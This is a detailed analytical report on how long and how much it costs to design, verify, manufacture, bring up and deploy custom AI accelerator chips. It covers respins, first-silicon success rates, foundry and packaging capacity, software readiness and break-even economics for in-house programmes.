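Longer wires can make signals late. At one gigahertz, a signal has 1,000 picoseconds to travel from one register, through the gates, to the next. If the gates take 400 picoseconds and the designers expect the wires to take 500, the signal arrives in time. If the actual layout puts the two registers further apart and the wires take 700, the signal arrives 100 picoseconds late. Engineers can try stronger gates or move the blocks closer together. If neither works, they have to add a register halfway, which delays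 the result by one clock cycle. Adding it changes the RTL, and the verification team has to recheck every block that relied on the old timing.

The signals must also arrive on time in chips that were made slightly slow or fast, at voltages somewhat above and below the target, and at all permitted temperatures. Wong and colleagues give a range of −40 to 125 °C for car chips, compared with 0 to 105 °C for consumer chips. Power checks are especially important in accelerators, because thousands of multipliers switching on the same clock tick can pull down the local voltage and slow the gates. Engineers can add metal to the power wiring, but this leaves less room for signal wires.

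At sign-off, the team runs the final timing and power checks, compares the layout with the list of gates, and tests it against the foundry's rules on the widths and spacings of shapes. The manual for these rules can exceed 1,000 pages for an advanced process.

By this time the RTL is frozen too, and the team accepts only corrections that pass a formal review. Engineers can make some late fixes with spare gates placed across the layout in advance, but others have to go back through synthesis, placement and wiring. Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, writes that design problems used to take weeks to fix, or a quarter in hard cases, but that teams can now often deal with them in days. This is Chen's personal impression from project reviews.

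A team that wants the newest manufacturing process can also expect rework, because the foundry is still revising its rules. Design typically begins with version 0.5 of the foundry's design kit, which has incomplete models, and production chips tape out on version 1.0. Intel shared version 0.5 for its 18A process with lead customers in March 2023 and released version 1.0 sixteen months later.

### How often first silicon works

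Siemens and Wilson Research Group have surveyed chip engineers since 2007. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits, the category that includes accelerators. The other 284 worked on FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips. Only 5% of the fixed-circuit group, or about 16 people, reported first-silicon success, which means that a chip goes into production without a respin. Most projects were behind schedule.

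The first-time silicon success rate stayed near 30% for about twenty years. Siemens (2016) put it slightly above 30%, and Siemens (2021) put it at about 32% for the 2020 edition. It fell in the next edition, covered in Siemens' *Part 12*, and fell again in 2024, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

| Edition | First-silicon success | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
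| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

Part of this decline may come from a change in the survey. Until 2022, the organisers recruited participants from industry lists, including members of Siemens' own training site. Since 2024 they have used a commercial sample provider, and Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from the two periods as equivalent. The change casts doubt on the size of the drop from 24% to 14.4%, but it does not explain the earlier drop from 32% to 24% or the later one from 14.4% to 5%, because the recruitment method stayed the same during each of those.

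The 5% figure may describe chips like those in this report better than it describes the industry as a whole, because the 2026 sample contains a particularly large number of people from processor, GPU and AI accelerator projects. For the 2024 result, however, Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argued that there were too few of the most advanced designs to blame them.

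Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, so a respin does not always mean that the plan went wrong. The survey therefore does not show that 95% of chip projects fail, but a schedule that leaves no time for a respin is very optimistic.

Errors in the logic remain a major cause of respins. Participants in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) also reported problems with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Harry Foster, who leads the study, does not think the data support any single explanation for the decline in first-time-right designs. In the 2022 edition, design mistakes were the leading source of logic errors, and engineers often complained of incomplete, incorrect or changing specifications. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports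 that projects using formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer respins in 2024. Those projects may also have had more experienced teams.

### Larger teams and first-time teams

Chip companies have tried adding people. Between 2007 and 2022, the average project's demand for verification engineers grew by 6.2% a year and its demand for designers by 2.7%. Over fifteen years, that is about 2.5 times as many verification engineers and 1.5 times as many designers. Yet about two-thirds of projects still finished late, and verification still took around half of project time. The additional engineers seem mostly to have absorbed the extra work that larger chips require. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and design productivity by only about 20%.

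Much of the work is also hard to divide. Verification engineers spend more time on debugging than on anything else, and managers can't predict how long it will take. Nobody knows which block to correct until someone traces the wrong output back to its origin, perhaps thousands of clock cycles earlier. The correction then has to go through synthesis, layout and sign-off in order. If 9 months of work in a 21-month project could be divided freely and the other 12 had to be done in sequence, doubling the team would save at most four and a half months. It would actually save less, because engineers who are already busy would have to train the new ones.

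AI tools may ease the shortage of engineers, but their use is still uneven. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey said they used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated.

An established team starts a new chip with blocks that already work in silicon, test suites and reference models for those blocks, and scripts that take a design from RTL to sign-off. A first-time team has to create or buy all of this while it designs the chip. It also has less reason to trust its tests, so when one fails, the fault could be in the chip, the reference model or the scripts. The team may also have worse access to the foundry. The largest customers see early design kits three years or more before production, while ordinary customers get theirs later and have no say in the design rules.

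Foster argues in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that the decline is especially sharp among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that have begun designing chips. Foster thinks they underestimate verification and bring habits from software, where they can release early and patch later. The size of their disadvantage is uncertain because Foster gives no separate success rate for these companies, and Siemens sells verification tools. Experienced chipmakers can also run into trouble. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* blamed Intel's validation and verification after the company had made twelve revisions (steppings) of its Sapphire Rapids server processor and still had none ready for volume shipment.

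### Typical time to tape-out

Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives a common estimate of 18 to 24 months for designing a custom chip from scratch. The article compares this with OpenAI's nine months from initial design to tape-out, so the estimate presumably covers the same stages. It also says that Broadcom shortens projects by reusing its logic across customers' chips, which gives a first-time customer some of what an established team would have. HotHardware's estimate of two to three years also ends at tape-out but starts earlier, at the concept.

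Wei and colleagues give a longer norm of three to four years to tape-out, with more than 100 engineers. Neuchips taped out a 400-square-millimetre inference chip for TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 18 months with about 30 engineers, or 540 engineer-months, compared with at least 3,600 for the norm. Neuchips licensed many blocks from Synopsys and used its emulators and engineering support. Synopsys also published the account, and as a supplier it had an interest in a dramatic comparison. The 18 months leave out some preparation. Neuchips was responding to a call that Meta issued in 2019, and it announced the tape-out in summer 2022.

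Google's first TPU is the best counterexample to the rule that first-time teams are slow. Google Cloud says the chip took 15 months to design, verify, build and deploy, and tape-out came well before the end of that period. Google was still hiring designers and verification engineers during the project, and it shipped the first silicon without corrections. The chip was modest by current standards, with a 700-megahertz clock and a 28-nanometre process. Google had no earlier TPU design to reuse, but the project's technical lead, Jouppi, had been one of the principal architects of the MIPS processor.

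## From a finished design to chips in service

After tape-out, a company waits about six months for its first samples to be manufactured and packaged. OpenAI taped out its chip in November 2025, and by late August 2026 its engineers had been working with samples for three months, Shan and colleagues report. Volume production comes much later, because the company has to get the samples working, correct any faults, and then send production wafers through the same factory.

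### Masks, wafers and packages

A foundry builds a chip in layers, and each patterned layer needs at least one mask. Drawing one advanced mask takes a fast machine about 12 hours, and TSMC's 5-nanometre process uses roughly 65 masks, according to a reader's comment on SemiAnalysis. One machine would need about a month to draw the set, but a foundry can use several machines and start the first wafers once the masks for the lowest layers are ready.

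A wafer is a disc of silicon on which the foundry makes many chips at once. For each layer, the foundry deposits material, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes the film through the mask, etches away part of the surface and inspects the result. Processing a wafer takes 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to figures published by the Semiconductor Industry Association in 2021 and quoted in an article on EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* put the time for TSMC's 5-nanometre process at about three months in 2021 and forecast that 3-nanometre wafers would take much longer. The association's range still seems roughly right, given OpenAI's six months on a 3-nanometre process.

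Wafers spend most of this time waiting. Factories typically take one to two days per mask layer, but a forum post on SemiWiki estimates that the machines work on a wafer for only 5 to 16 of those hours. For 65 layers, that makes two to six weeks of processing within a total of 9 to 19 weeks. The simplest mathematical model of a queue shows why:

*T* = *s* / (1 − *u*)

Here *T* is the average time a job spends at a machine, including the wait, *s* is the processing time and *u* is the fraction of time the machine is busy. At 75% use, a job takes four times its processing time, and at 90% it takes ten times. Real factories schedule their work and do better than this, but jobs still wait longer as machines get busier. A foundry could shorten the queues by running fewer wafers, but its most advanced lithography machines cost about $150 million each, so it keeps them busy.

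A customer can pay to have its wafers processed ahead of others. A contributor to the SemiWiki thread *Durations of process steps* put the price of fast samples at less than 20% of the cost of 5-nanometre masks, or under 5% of the chip's development cost. A factory can do this for a few sample wafers but not for its whole output, and even a wafer that never waits takes weeks to process. More designers would not shorten that time, because each layer must be finished before the next is added.

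The foundry then tests every chip on the wafer, records which ones work and cuts the wafer into individual chips. Most large accelerators next go through TSMC's CoWoS process, which mounts the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a silicon base with very fine wiring. The process then attaches this assembly to a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives four to eight weeks for assembling and testing chips in general, but an accelerator has more parts to join than most. If each of eight memory stacks had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 8% of packages would fail, and each failure would waste a good processor and several good stacks.

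### Bring-up, and two kinds of respin

Engineers begin bring-up by applying power, starting the clocks, loading the first firmware and testing the memory and links. They then run kernels and whole models, and raise the clock speed until something fails. In simulation they could inspect any signal at any clock cycle, but on silicon they see only what the chip's debugging circuits expose. One fault can also hide others. If the memory controller doesn't work, nobody can properly test anything that depends on external memory. Extra engineers can work on independent faults, but when one fault blocks everyone, they have to wait until it is fixed.

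Good preparation shortens this stage. Microsoft tested its Maia 200 inference chip together with the network and software before first silicon. Microsoft's *Maia 200* reports that models were running within days of the first packaged chip arriving, and that the time from first silicon to the first data-centre rack was less than half that of comparable programmes. Microsoft chose the comparison and does not give the number of months. Meta designs its chips to fit existing racks, which Meta (2026) says gets them into production sooner. Even so, Techzine's *Meta shifts to AI inference with its future chips* reported that when Meta described its MTIA 400 chip in March 2026, the chip had finished laboratory testing but was still on its way to data centres.

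The cheapest way to deal with a fault is to work around it in firmware. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used firmware updates to limit the effects of silicon defects in MTIA 2i, a chip that mainly selects posts and advertisements for users. Meta also had to deal with memory errors and reduce the power set aside for each chip, tasks it had not foreseen or had put off during design.

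If firmware cannot help, the team needs a respin. A chip's transistors sit beneath a stack of metal wiring layers. In a metal-only respin, engineers change only the wiring, usually in the upper layers. The new wires connect spare gates that the engineers placed in the layout before tape-out. Eternal Learning's *Metal ECO flow*, a guide for chip engineers, says such a change usually needs two to four new masks, compared with around 100 for a complete respin.

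Metal-only respins also save time in the factory. The foundry can finish a few wafers as samples and hold the rest after it has made the transistors. When the new masks arrive, it uses them to finish the held wafers. If 20 mask layers remain, at one to two days each, finishing a held wafer takes about three to six weeks, compared with 14 to 20 weeks for a new wafer.

A full respin changes the transistors. Engineers need one when the chip lacks a block of logic, or when the nearest spare gates are too few or too far away. The corrected design goes back through layout and sign-off, the foundry makes new masks for the lower layers, and production restarts with blank wafers. Any wafers held from the old design are useless unless the company can sell chips with the fault.

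Two readers of SemiAnalysis disagreed about the cost of a respin. One argued that it costs much less than the original masks because the team has already done most of the checking and calculation. The other replied that at advanced nodes, changing the transistors also changes most of the lower wiring, so the masks cost nearly as much as a full new set. They could both be right, since the first was counting engineering work rather than masks.

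Chipmakers commonly change the number in a chip's name after a metal-only respin, from A0 to A1, and the letter after a full respin, from A0 to B0. Tesla's first inference chip and OpenAI's Jalapeño both have a B0 stepping, and Nvidia had to change a mask for its Blackwell GPUs. Companies also use respins to improve efficiency, so a new stepping does not always mean the first one failed.

### What qualification adds for a car chip

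Before volume production, a chipmaker has to show that its chips will keep working for years. Carmakers generally expect a chip to pass AEC-Q100, the industry's standard set of stress tests. One test runs 77 chips from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at the highest temperature for their grade, and none may fail. If 1% of chips were bad enough to fail, all 231 would still pass about 10% of the time (0.99^231), so a clean result gives roughly 90% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. Other tests heat and cool the chips repeatedly or expose them to humidity. All these tests can run at the same time, but adding staff doesn't shorten any of them.

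Makers of driving computers must also show that the chip detects dangerous faults, or that the car stays safe when it doesn't. Designers plan for this from the start, for example by adding error checks to memories, but the evidence has to apply to the production chip. A full respin late in the project can therefore force the maker to repeat stress tests as well as manufacturing.

Electrek's *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as the typical time from tape-out to volume production for a car-grade AI accelerator. Tesla taped out its AI5 chip in April 2026 and expected volume production in mid-2027, about 14 months later. It also wants several hundred thousand finished boards in stock before it switches its production lines, since a carmaker that changes computers needs enough to supply the whole line. A data-centre operator can start using the first thousand chips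 as soon as they arrive.

### Competing for wafers, packaging and memory

A company with a working chip still has to get it made in volume. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as extremely tight (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Two months later, Monica Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported shortages in the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes too, with Nvidia and Apple dominating the available capacity. HBM was also scarce.

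TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC's expanding 3-nanometre output was heading for 180,000 wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter of 2026, two to three months ahead of expectations. But packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). A company that asks for capacity only after its samples work is competing for lines that suppliers planned and sold much earlier. It may also pay more if packaging prices rise, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests they could.

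Nvidia reserves supplies and production capacity years ahead. Its commitments for memory had reached $160 billion by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. By November its commitments had grown to $390 billion, or $540 billion including those to customers, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals that reserve capacity at nearly every stage of production through 2028. Under one agreement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Kinsus will expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold, with the addition due in the third quarter of 2028 (NVIDIA, 2026).

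Suppliers can build capacity for a customer that promises to buy it, and a large vendor can make that promise more safely than a company with a single new chip. If one of the vendor's chips needs a respin, it may be able to use the reserved wafers and packaging for another product. The company with one chip must either reserve capacity before it knows whether the chip works or join the queue afterwards. If it reserves early and the chip then needs a full respin, it may pay for capacity it can't use.

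Nvidia's Rubin GPU has ramped up much faster than OpenAI's first chip. Shan and colleagues date Rubin's tape-out to October 2025, a month before OpenAI's. Systems built around Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2026, while OpenAI expects most of its chip's output at the end of 2027. Supply may explain part of the gap, but Nvidia also had existing customers and an experienced team, and OpenAI was still producing a new stepping.

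Chen's *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026) reported in July that even Nvidia was short of advanced wafers and packaging. An in-house programme with enough volume can also obtain more capacity. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, received more 3-nanometre capacity after Amazon increased its tape-outs. Broadcom is one of the large customers behind TSMC's 3-nanometre expansion, so a company that uses Broadcom as a design partner may benefit from its standing with TSMC.

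Some designs avoid HBM, the scarcest part. Meta's MTIA 2i instead uses LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory common in phones, along with a large SRAM. This suits the recommendation models it was designed for. But its external memory delivers about 0.2 terabytes a second, compared with 15.4 for OpenAI's chip, so it would be very slow at decode for a large language model.

### Software as part of the schedule

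A chip that passes every hardware test is useless until software can run models on it. It needs kernels, a compiler to translate models into instructions, and a serving system to group users' requests, manage their key-value caches and recover when a chip fails. Engineers also need debugging tools to trace wrong results and delays to their source.

Teams write much of a chip's software before the silicon arrives, using simulators and emulators. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's simulator predicts the chip's speed to within 5% of the measured value, so its engineers can compare kernels without a physical chip. Some faults appear only on real hardware, though, and the first stepping (version of the silicon) may be hard to inspect. OpenAI's A0 chips had limited support for tracing, which records what the chip does as it runs. The company improved tracing for the next stepping.

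An established vendor already has most of this software. Nvidia's customers have written programs for CUDA, its programming platform, for almost twenty years, and many of those programs run on a new GPU with few changes. Engineers still have to tune the programs, but they start with working code, familiar tools and a long record of bugs that other users have found. A company that switches to an unfamiliar chip has to pay to convert its code, retrain engineers and check that its models give the same answers.

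An in-house team that runs only its own company's models needs fast kernels only for the operations those models use. OpenAI had no kernels for multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's way of shrinking the key-value cache, until it tested a DeepSeek model for SemiAnalysis. It could then have AI write them. A vendor selling to DeepSeek's users could not have left them out. Meta likewise kept GPUs for the models that its MTIA 2i chip does not support.

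A new team may benefit from having no old programs to keep compatible. Shan and colleagues suggest this as one reason OpenAI's software progressed so fast. But an in-house team has to keep updating its software as models change. Some of the recommendation models that Meta's MTIA 2i chip runs were developed after the chip's design was frozen, and they are far more complex than their predecessors.

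Meta's *The Need for Speed* (2025) describes how software and supporting systems can delay the use of a finished chip, even one from Nvidia. Meta's racks of A100 GPUs entered production in the early 2020s, about 20 months after the chip became generally available. Training jobs stalled or failed, users had few tools for finding out why, and support in the training software was patchy. The networks, storage and services that feed data to the GPUs also had to be ready. Pandemic shortages and the racks themselves contributed to the delay, and Meta does not say how many months each cause added.

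Meta's teams had also disagreed about when hardware was ready. A hardware engineer might call a rack ready when it started reliably and had working drivers, while an advertising engineer needed real models to run at the expected speed. For its next platform, built on Nvidia's H100, Meta required its five most important product groups to run production work and let them block the launch. Engineers also installed new samples and ran real workloads on them within hours, while the hardware could still change. After these changes, the delay fell to four months.

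Meta reports a delay of one month for one of its own MTIA chips. This figure is not directly comparable with those for bought chips, because Meta measures the delay from the date a supplier makes a chip generally available, and an in-house chip has no such date. Meta's engineers could also prepare for their own chip much earlier than for a GPU. The fall from 20 months to four is better evidence that earlier software work saves time, because both of those chips were bought.

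Software can also leave parts of a chip unused after it enters service. Meta built two features into MTIA 2i before it knew whether its models could use them. The first can double the chip's peak arithmetic rate when half the weights in each group of four are zero. Coburn and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta was not yet using it widely, because forcing so many weights to zero made its recommendation models less accurate. The second, weight compression, was hard to exploit because few of Meta's models stored their weights in the 8-bit format that compresses well.

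Shan and colleagues suggest a more recent example. Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published early results for Rubin in July 2026, but by late August Nvidia had not let the analysts run and release their own benchmarks, which OpenAI had allowed. They infer that Nvidia's software for the chip was still immature. A vendor may have other reasons for restricting tests, and judging by the $20 billion quarter, any such problem did not stop customers taking delivery.

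### A calendar for a first chip

The table shows a timeline for an illustrative first data-centre chip, in months from the architecture freeze. The 21-month project in the previous section spent its first four months on modelling, leaving 17 months between the freeze and tape-out.

| Work | Months without a respin | Months with a full respin |
|---|---|---|
| RTL, verification and layout, ending in tape-out | 0–17 | 0–17 |
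| Software on simulators and emulators | 3–23 | 3–23 |
| A0 masks | 17–18 | 17–18 |
| A0 wafers | 18–22 | 18–22 |
| A0 packaging | 22–23 | 22–23 |
| A0 bring-up (and qualification, if no respin) | 23–27 | 23–27 |
| Correction of the design, ending in a second tape-out | none | 25–28 |
| B0 masks | none | 28–29 |
| B0 wafers | none | 29–33 |
| B0 packaging | none | 33–34 |
| B0 bring-up and qualification | none | 34–36 |
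| Production wafers | 27–31 | 36–40 |
| Production packaging and testing | 31–33 | 40–42 |
| Volume ramp | 33–39 | 42–48 |

The wafer and packaging times come from the ranges above, assuming that samples are packaged faster than production chips. The six-month ramp is based on the Semiconductor Industry Association's estimate that raising a chip's yield and output takes around 24 weeks. The times for bring-up and correction are assumptions, since companies rarely publish them. Without a respin, the first production chips arrive 16 months after tape-out, and full volume follows six months later.

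The full respin adds nine months, six of them for making and packaging new samples. A metal-only respin might add about two. If engineers found the fault in month 25, they could have new wiring masks in month 26, finish the held wafers in month 27, package them in month 28 and check them by month 29, two months after the original design would have been released.

The software team can keep working on A0 chips during a respin if the fault allows. OpenAI's benchmark results, for instance, came from A0 chips while B0 was in the factory. A confident company could order production wafers in month 23, as soon as the samples arrive, and receive its first production chips up to four months earlier. If bring-up then revealed a fault in the transistors, the company would have to scrap most of those wafers.

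## What delay and another round cost, and how to judge a programme

The full respin in the illustrative calendar took nine months. How much that delay harms the programme depends on what the company has already spent, how many chips it needs and how quickly vendors improve their own chips in the meantime.

### Where the development money goes

Most of the money pays engineers. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) estimates that chip companies without factories also spend $80,000 to $150,000 per engineer each year on design software, licensed blocks and verification. A mask set for an advanced chip costs about $40 million. *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (SemiAnalysis, 2022) reports that the price of a set has risen with each new process, from just over $1 million at 28 nanometres to more than $10 million at 7.

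The table combines these figures into a budget for an illustrative accelerator. The team sizes, prototype costs and annual cost of $400,000 per engineer (including benefits and overheads) are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware engineers | 250 people for two years | 200 |
| Design software, licensed blocks, verification tools | $80,000–150,000 per hardware engineer per year | 40–75 |
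| Masks | One full set | 40 |
| Prototypes | Sample wafers, packages, test boards | 20 |
| Software engineers | 150 people for three years | 180 |
| Total | | 480–515 |

Pay makes up about three-quarters of this total, and masks make up less than a tenth. Some costs are hard to assign to a single chip. A large customer may install $50 million worth of emulators and use them for several designs. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Broadcom's custom-chip group spends $200–500 million a year on design software, licensed blocks and emulators, which it can spread over all its customers' projects.

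Published totals for chip design range from $35 million to $725 million. The highest is an estimate for a large 2-nanometre chip by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), which attributed $314 million of it to software and $154 million to verification. Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, objects that this figure describes a company that has no reusable designs and develops everything itself. Start-ups license what they can, and large chipmakers already own working blocks and code. The Semiconductor Industry Association's figure of $542 million for a chip on the newest process of 2020 also comes from IBS. Marvell's *Custom silicon a sea change for semiconductors* gives a lower figure, more than $300 million for a leading-edge processor, but Marvell is a design partner and benefits if customers think that designing alone is expensive.

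SemiAnalysis dismissed the totals published by IDC and McKinsey as far too high. It had worked with several start-ups that built 7-nanometre chips for $50–75 million each, including all their software. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023), a proposal for supercomputers that serve language models, gives the lowest estimate, about $35 million for a 7-nanometre accelerator, including server design.

Differences in manufacturing process explain part of this range, but the assumed amount of labour probably explains more. Zhang and colleagues assumed 65 engineer-years for an inference accelerator, the average of the figures for a research test chip and Tesla's first inference chip. At $400,000 per engineer-year, that comes to $26 million, compared with $380 million for the 950 engineer-years in the table. For a large data-centre accelerator on a current process, $300–700 million seems a reasonable range, and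 the half a billion dollars that Jayaprakash's industry sources gave is in the middle of it.

Some companies are trying to lower this cost. TYLsemi, a start-up, offers ready-made chiplets, small dies that a customer combines with its own in one package. The company believes it can cut development cost by almost half and development time by more than half (Wheatley, 2026, *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding*). These figures are targets, since the company had only just launched.

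### How many chips repay the cost

A company recovers its development cost through the savings on each chip it installs. The break-even number of chips is

*N* = *D* / (*rV* − *C*)

Here *D* is the development cost, *V* is the price of the vendor's chip, *C* is the cost of making one more in-house chip, and *r* is the useful work the in-house chip does relative to the vendor chip on sale at the same date. One in-house chip replaces *r* vendor chips, so the buyer avoids spending *rV* and spends *C* instead.

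Suppose *D* is $500 million, *V* is $30,000, *C* is $12,000 and *r* is 0.8. Each chip then replaces $24,000 of purchases and saves a net $12,000, so the company breaks even at about 41,700 chips.

Zhang and colleagues use a related formula that works in money instead of chips:

return = *T* (*S* − 1) / (*DS*)

*T* is what the workload would cost on existing hardware, including electricity and other running costs, and *S* is the factor by which the new chip improves work per dollar. The company breaks even when the return reaches 1. Ignoring running costs, *S* is *rV*/*C*, which is 2 in the example, so the chip pays for itself if it replaces $1 billion of vendor chips.

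TMTPost's *ASIC商业化，拐点已至*, a June 2026 Chinese article on custom chips, quotes estimates by SemiAnalysis and Bernstein that custom chips cost 40–65% less to own and run than GPUs in large inference deployments. The 50% saving in the example falls within that range, although the estimates presumably cover only chips that reached service.

The result depends heavily on *D*. Using an estimate that running ChatGPT on GPUs cost $255 million a year, *Chiplet Cloud* calculated that a $35 million chip needed to improve cost per token by a factor of only 1.14 to pay for itself. If development cost $500 million and the annual bill were the same, the company would need about two years to recover its investment, even if the new chips cost nothing to make or run.

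### What a late chip costs

When a chip is late, the company has to compare it with a newer vendor chip. If vendors double the work they deliver per dollar every two years, a year's delay divides *r* by the square root of 2, so 0.8 becomes about 0.57. Each in-house chip then saves only about $4,970, even though it works exactly as planned.

Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a respin on a leading-edge process costs $50–100 million and delays the product by 6–12 months. The table uses the top of both ranges.

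| Case | *D* ($ million) | *r* | Saving per chip | Break-even (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 500 | 0.80 | $12,000 | 41,700 |
| Respin cost, but no delay | 600 | 0.80 | $12,000 | 50,000 |
| 12 months late | 500 | 0.57 | $4,970 | 100,600 |
| 12 months late, with respin cost | 600 | 0.57 | $4,970 | 120,700 |
| 24 months late | 500 | 0.40 | $0 | Never |

A one-year delay raises break-even by 58,900 chips, far more than the 8,300 added by spending another $100 million on a respin. With a two-year delay, the in-house chip costs as much as the vendor chips it replaces, and no volume can recover the development cost. A full respin that cost $100 million and took nine months, as in the earlier calendar, would put break-even at about 92,200 chips.

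The effect in money is smaller but still large. The company would have to replace $1.7 billion of vendor chips instead of $1 billion after a year's delay, or about $2 billion with the respin. These figures leave out the team's pay during the extra year, which would add $160 million if all 400 engineers in the budget stayed on the project.

The table also assumes that all the chips arrive at once. If the company installs them evenly over a year while vendors keep improving, the average *r* for a chip that ships on time is about 0.68, and break-even rises from 41,700 to about 60,400.

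How much a delay matters also depends on how fast vendors improve their chips, which is an assumption here. If they took three years to double work per dollar, a year's delay would raise break-even to 70,900 chips instead of 100,600. A better chip can also tolerate more delay. With an *r* of 1.2, break-even would be 20,800 chips if the chip arrived on time and 37,200 if it arrived a year late.

Delay also costs vendors money, through lost sales rather than lost savings. Kundojjala and colleagues calculate that finishing a design in 18 months instead of 24 is worth more than $100 million for a product with $200 million in sales. More than half the sales would then depend on a six-month lead, which is plausible only for a product with a short life. Wong and colleagues put the cost of even a three-month delay at billions of dollars, which fits only the largest sellers.

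### What the formula leaves out

Electricity costs can favour either chip. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing one kilowatt all year costs about $700. If the in-house chip needs half a kilowatt less for the same work, it saves about $1,750 over five years, which would lower the break-even volume in the year-late case from 100,600 chips to about 74,400. The benefit is larger for a company that is short of power, as OpenAI is.

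Software costs also continue after launch. Employing the 150 software engineers in the budget for three more years would cost $180 million and raise break-even for the on-time chip to about 56,700. Companies also need software engineers when they use vendors' chips, so only the extra engineers needed for an in-house chip should count.

The price *V* is a poor guide to an in-house chip's value when a company cannot buy as many vendor chips as it wants. The alternative may then be to turn customers away, in which case the in-house chip is worth the profit from serving them. A chip that looks too expensive in the formula can still be a good investment during a shortage if the company can get wafers and memory for it.

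An in-house chip may also help a company negotiate with vendors. A 5% discount on $10 billion of vendor chips would save $500 million, enough to pay for the whole programme even if the company's own chip did very little work. The formula would make such a programme look worse, because a discount lowers *V*. If *V* falls from $30,000 to $27,000, break-even rises from 41,700 to 52,100 chips. Outsiders can rarely measure this benefit, since they do not know what the buyer would have paid without its own chip.

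The formula also assumes the project succeeds. If a company thought it had a one-in-three chance of cancelling the chip after spending all the money, it would need to plan for 62,500 chips to break even on average.

### Each generation needs a new design

A custom chip that saves money at launch soon stops being worth buying. In the example, a chip that launches on time saves nothing on new purchases after two years, because vendors' chips by then match its cost. Chips already in service can stay in use much longer because the company has already paid for them.

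The illustrative calendar runs for about three years from the modelling before the freeze to the start of volume production. A company with a single team that finished each chip before starting the next would therefore have a competitive chip to install for only two years out of every three. To release a chip every year, it would need three projects in progress at once: one in early design, one approaching tape-out and one in bring-up or production.

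When projects overlap, delays spread from one chip to the next. Wong and colleagues describe how companies set strict completion dates so that engineers can move on to the next chip. If a respin keeps the verification team on the old chip for nine months, the next one starts late or without its most experienced people. Google ran into this problem with TPU v3.

Later generations should be cheaper because the team can reuse blocks, tests and software. If the second chip cost $300 million, the company would break even on it at 25,000 chips. But it has to break even again with every generation. To recover $500 million of development cost, a vendor that sells a million chips needs $500 from each, while a company that installs 50,000 needs $10,000 from each.

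### Does the cost of iteration sink in-house programmes?

SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that delays had killed chip projects at Meta and Microsoft, and warned that they could ruin start-ups. Failed in-house chips are usually blamed on the cost of each round of corrections. TMTPost estimates that even a small architectural mistake after tape-out costs hundreds of millions of dollars and causes a delay of several months, more than Kundojjala and colleagues estimate for a respin.

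For the largest companies, the direct cost of a respin is too small to explain a cancellation. TMTPost expects the four big cloud companies to invest $700–775 billion in AI in 2026, and a $100 million respin would be about 0.014% of that. Intel could afford a dozen steppings of one server processor because it sells so many, and SemiAnalysis considered the delays a much bigger problem for it than the cost of the masks. A start-up is more exposed, because at current prices one respin could cost more than the entire $50–75 million that the start-ups SemiAnalysis described spent on their 7-nanometre chips.

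Delay is a more convincing cause, but several other problems can do as much damage to a chip that arrives on time:

- **A changed workload.** If new models suit the chip badly and *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, break-even rises to about 166,700 chips, which is worse than a year's delay.
- **Weak software.** Kernels that reach only 70% of the planned speed reduce *r* to 0.56, with almost the same effect as a year's delay.
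- **Low volume.** A company that needs only 20,000 of the example's chips saves $240 million and loses $260 million overall, even if the first silicon is perfect.
- **Lost staff and internal disputes.** TMTPost reports that after Meta bought the chip start-up Rivos, conflicts over pay and over whose technology to use delayed several projects.

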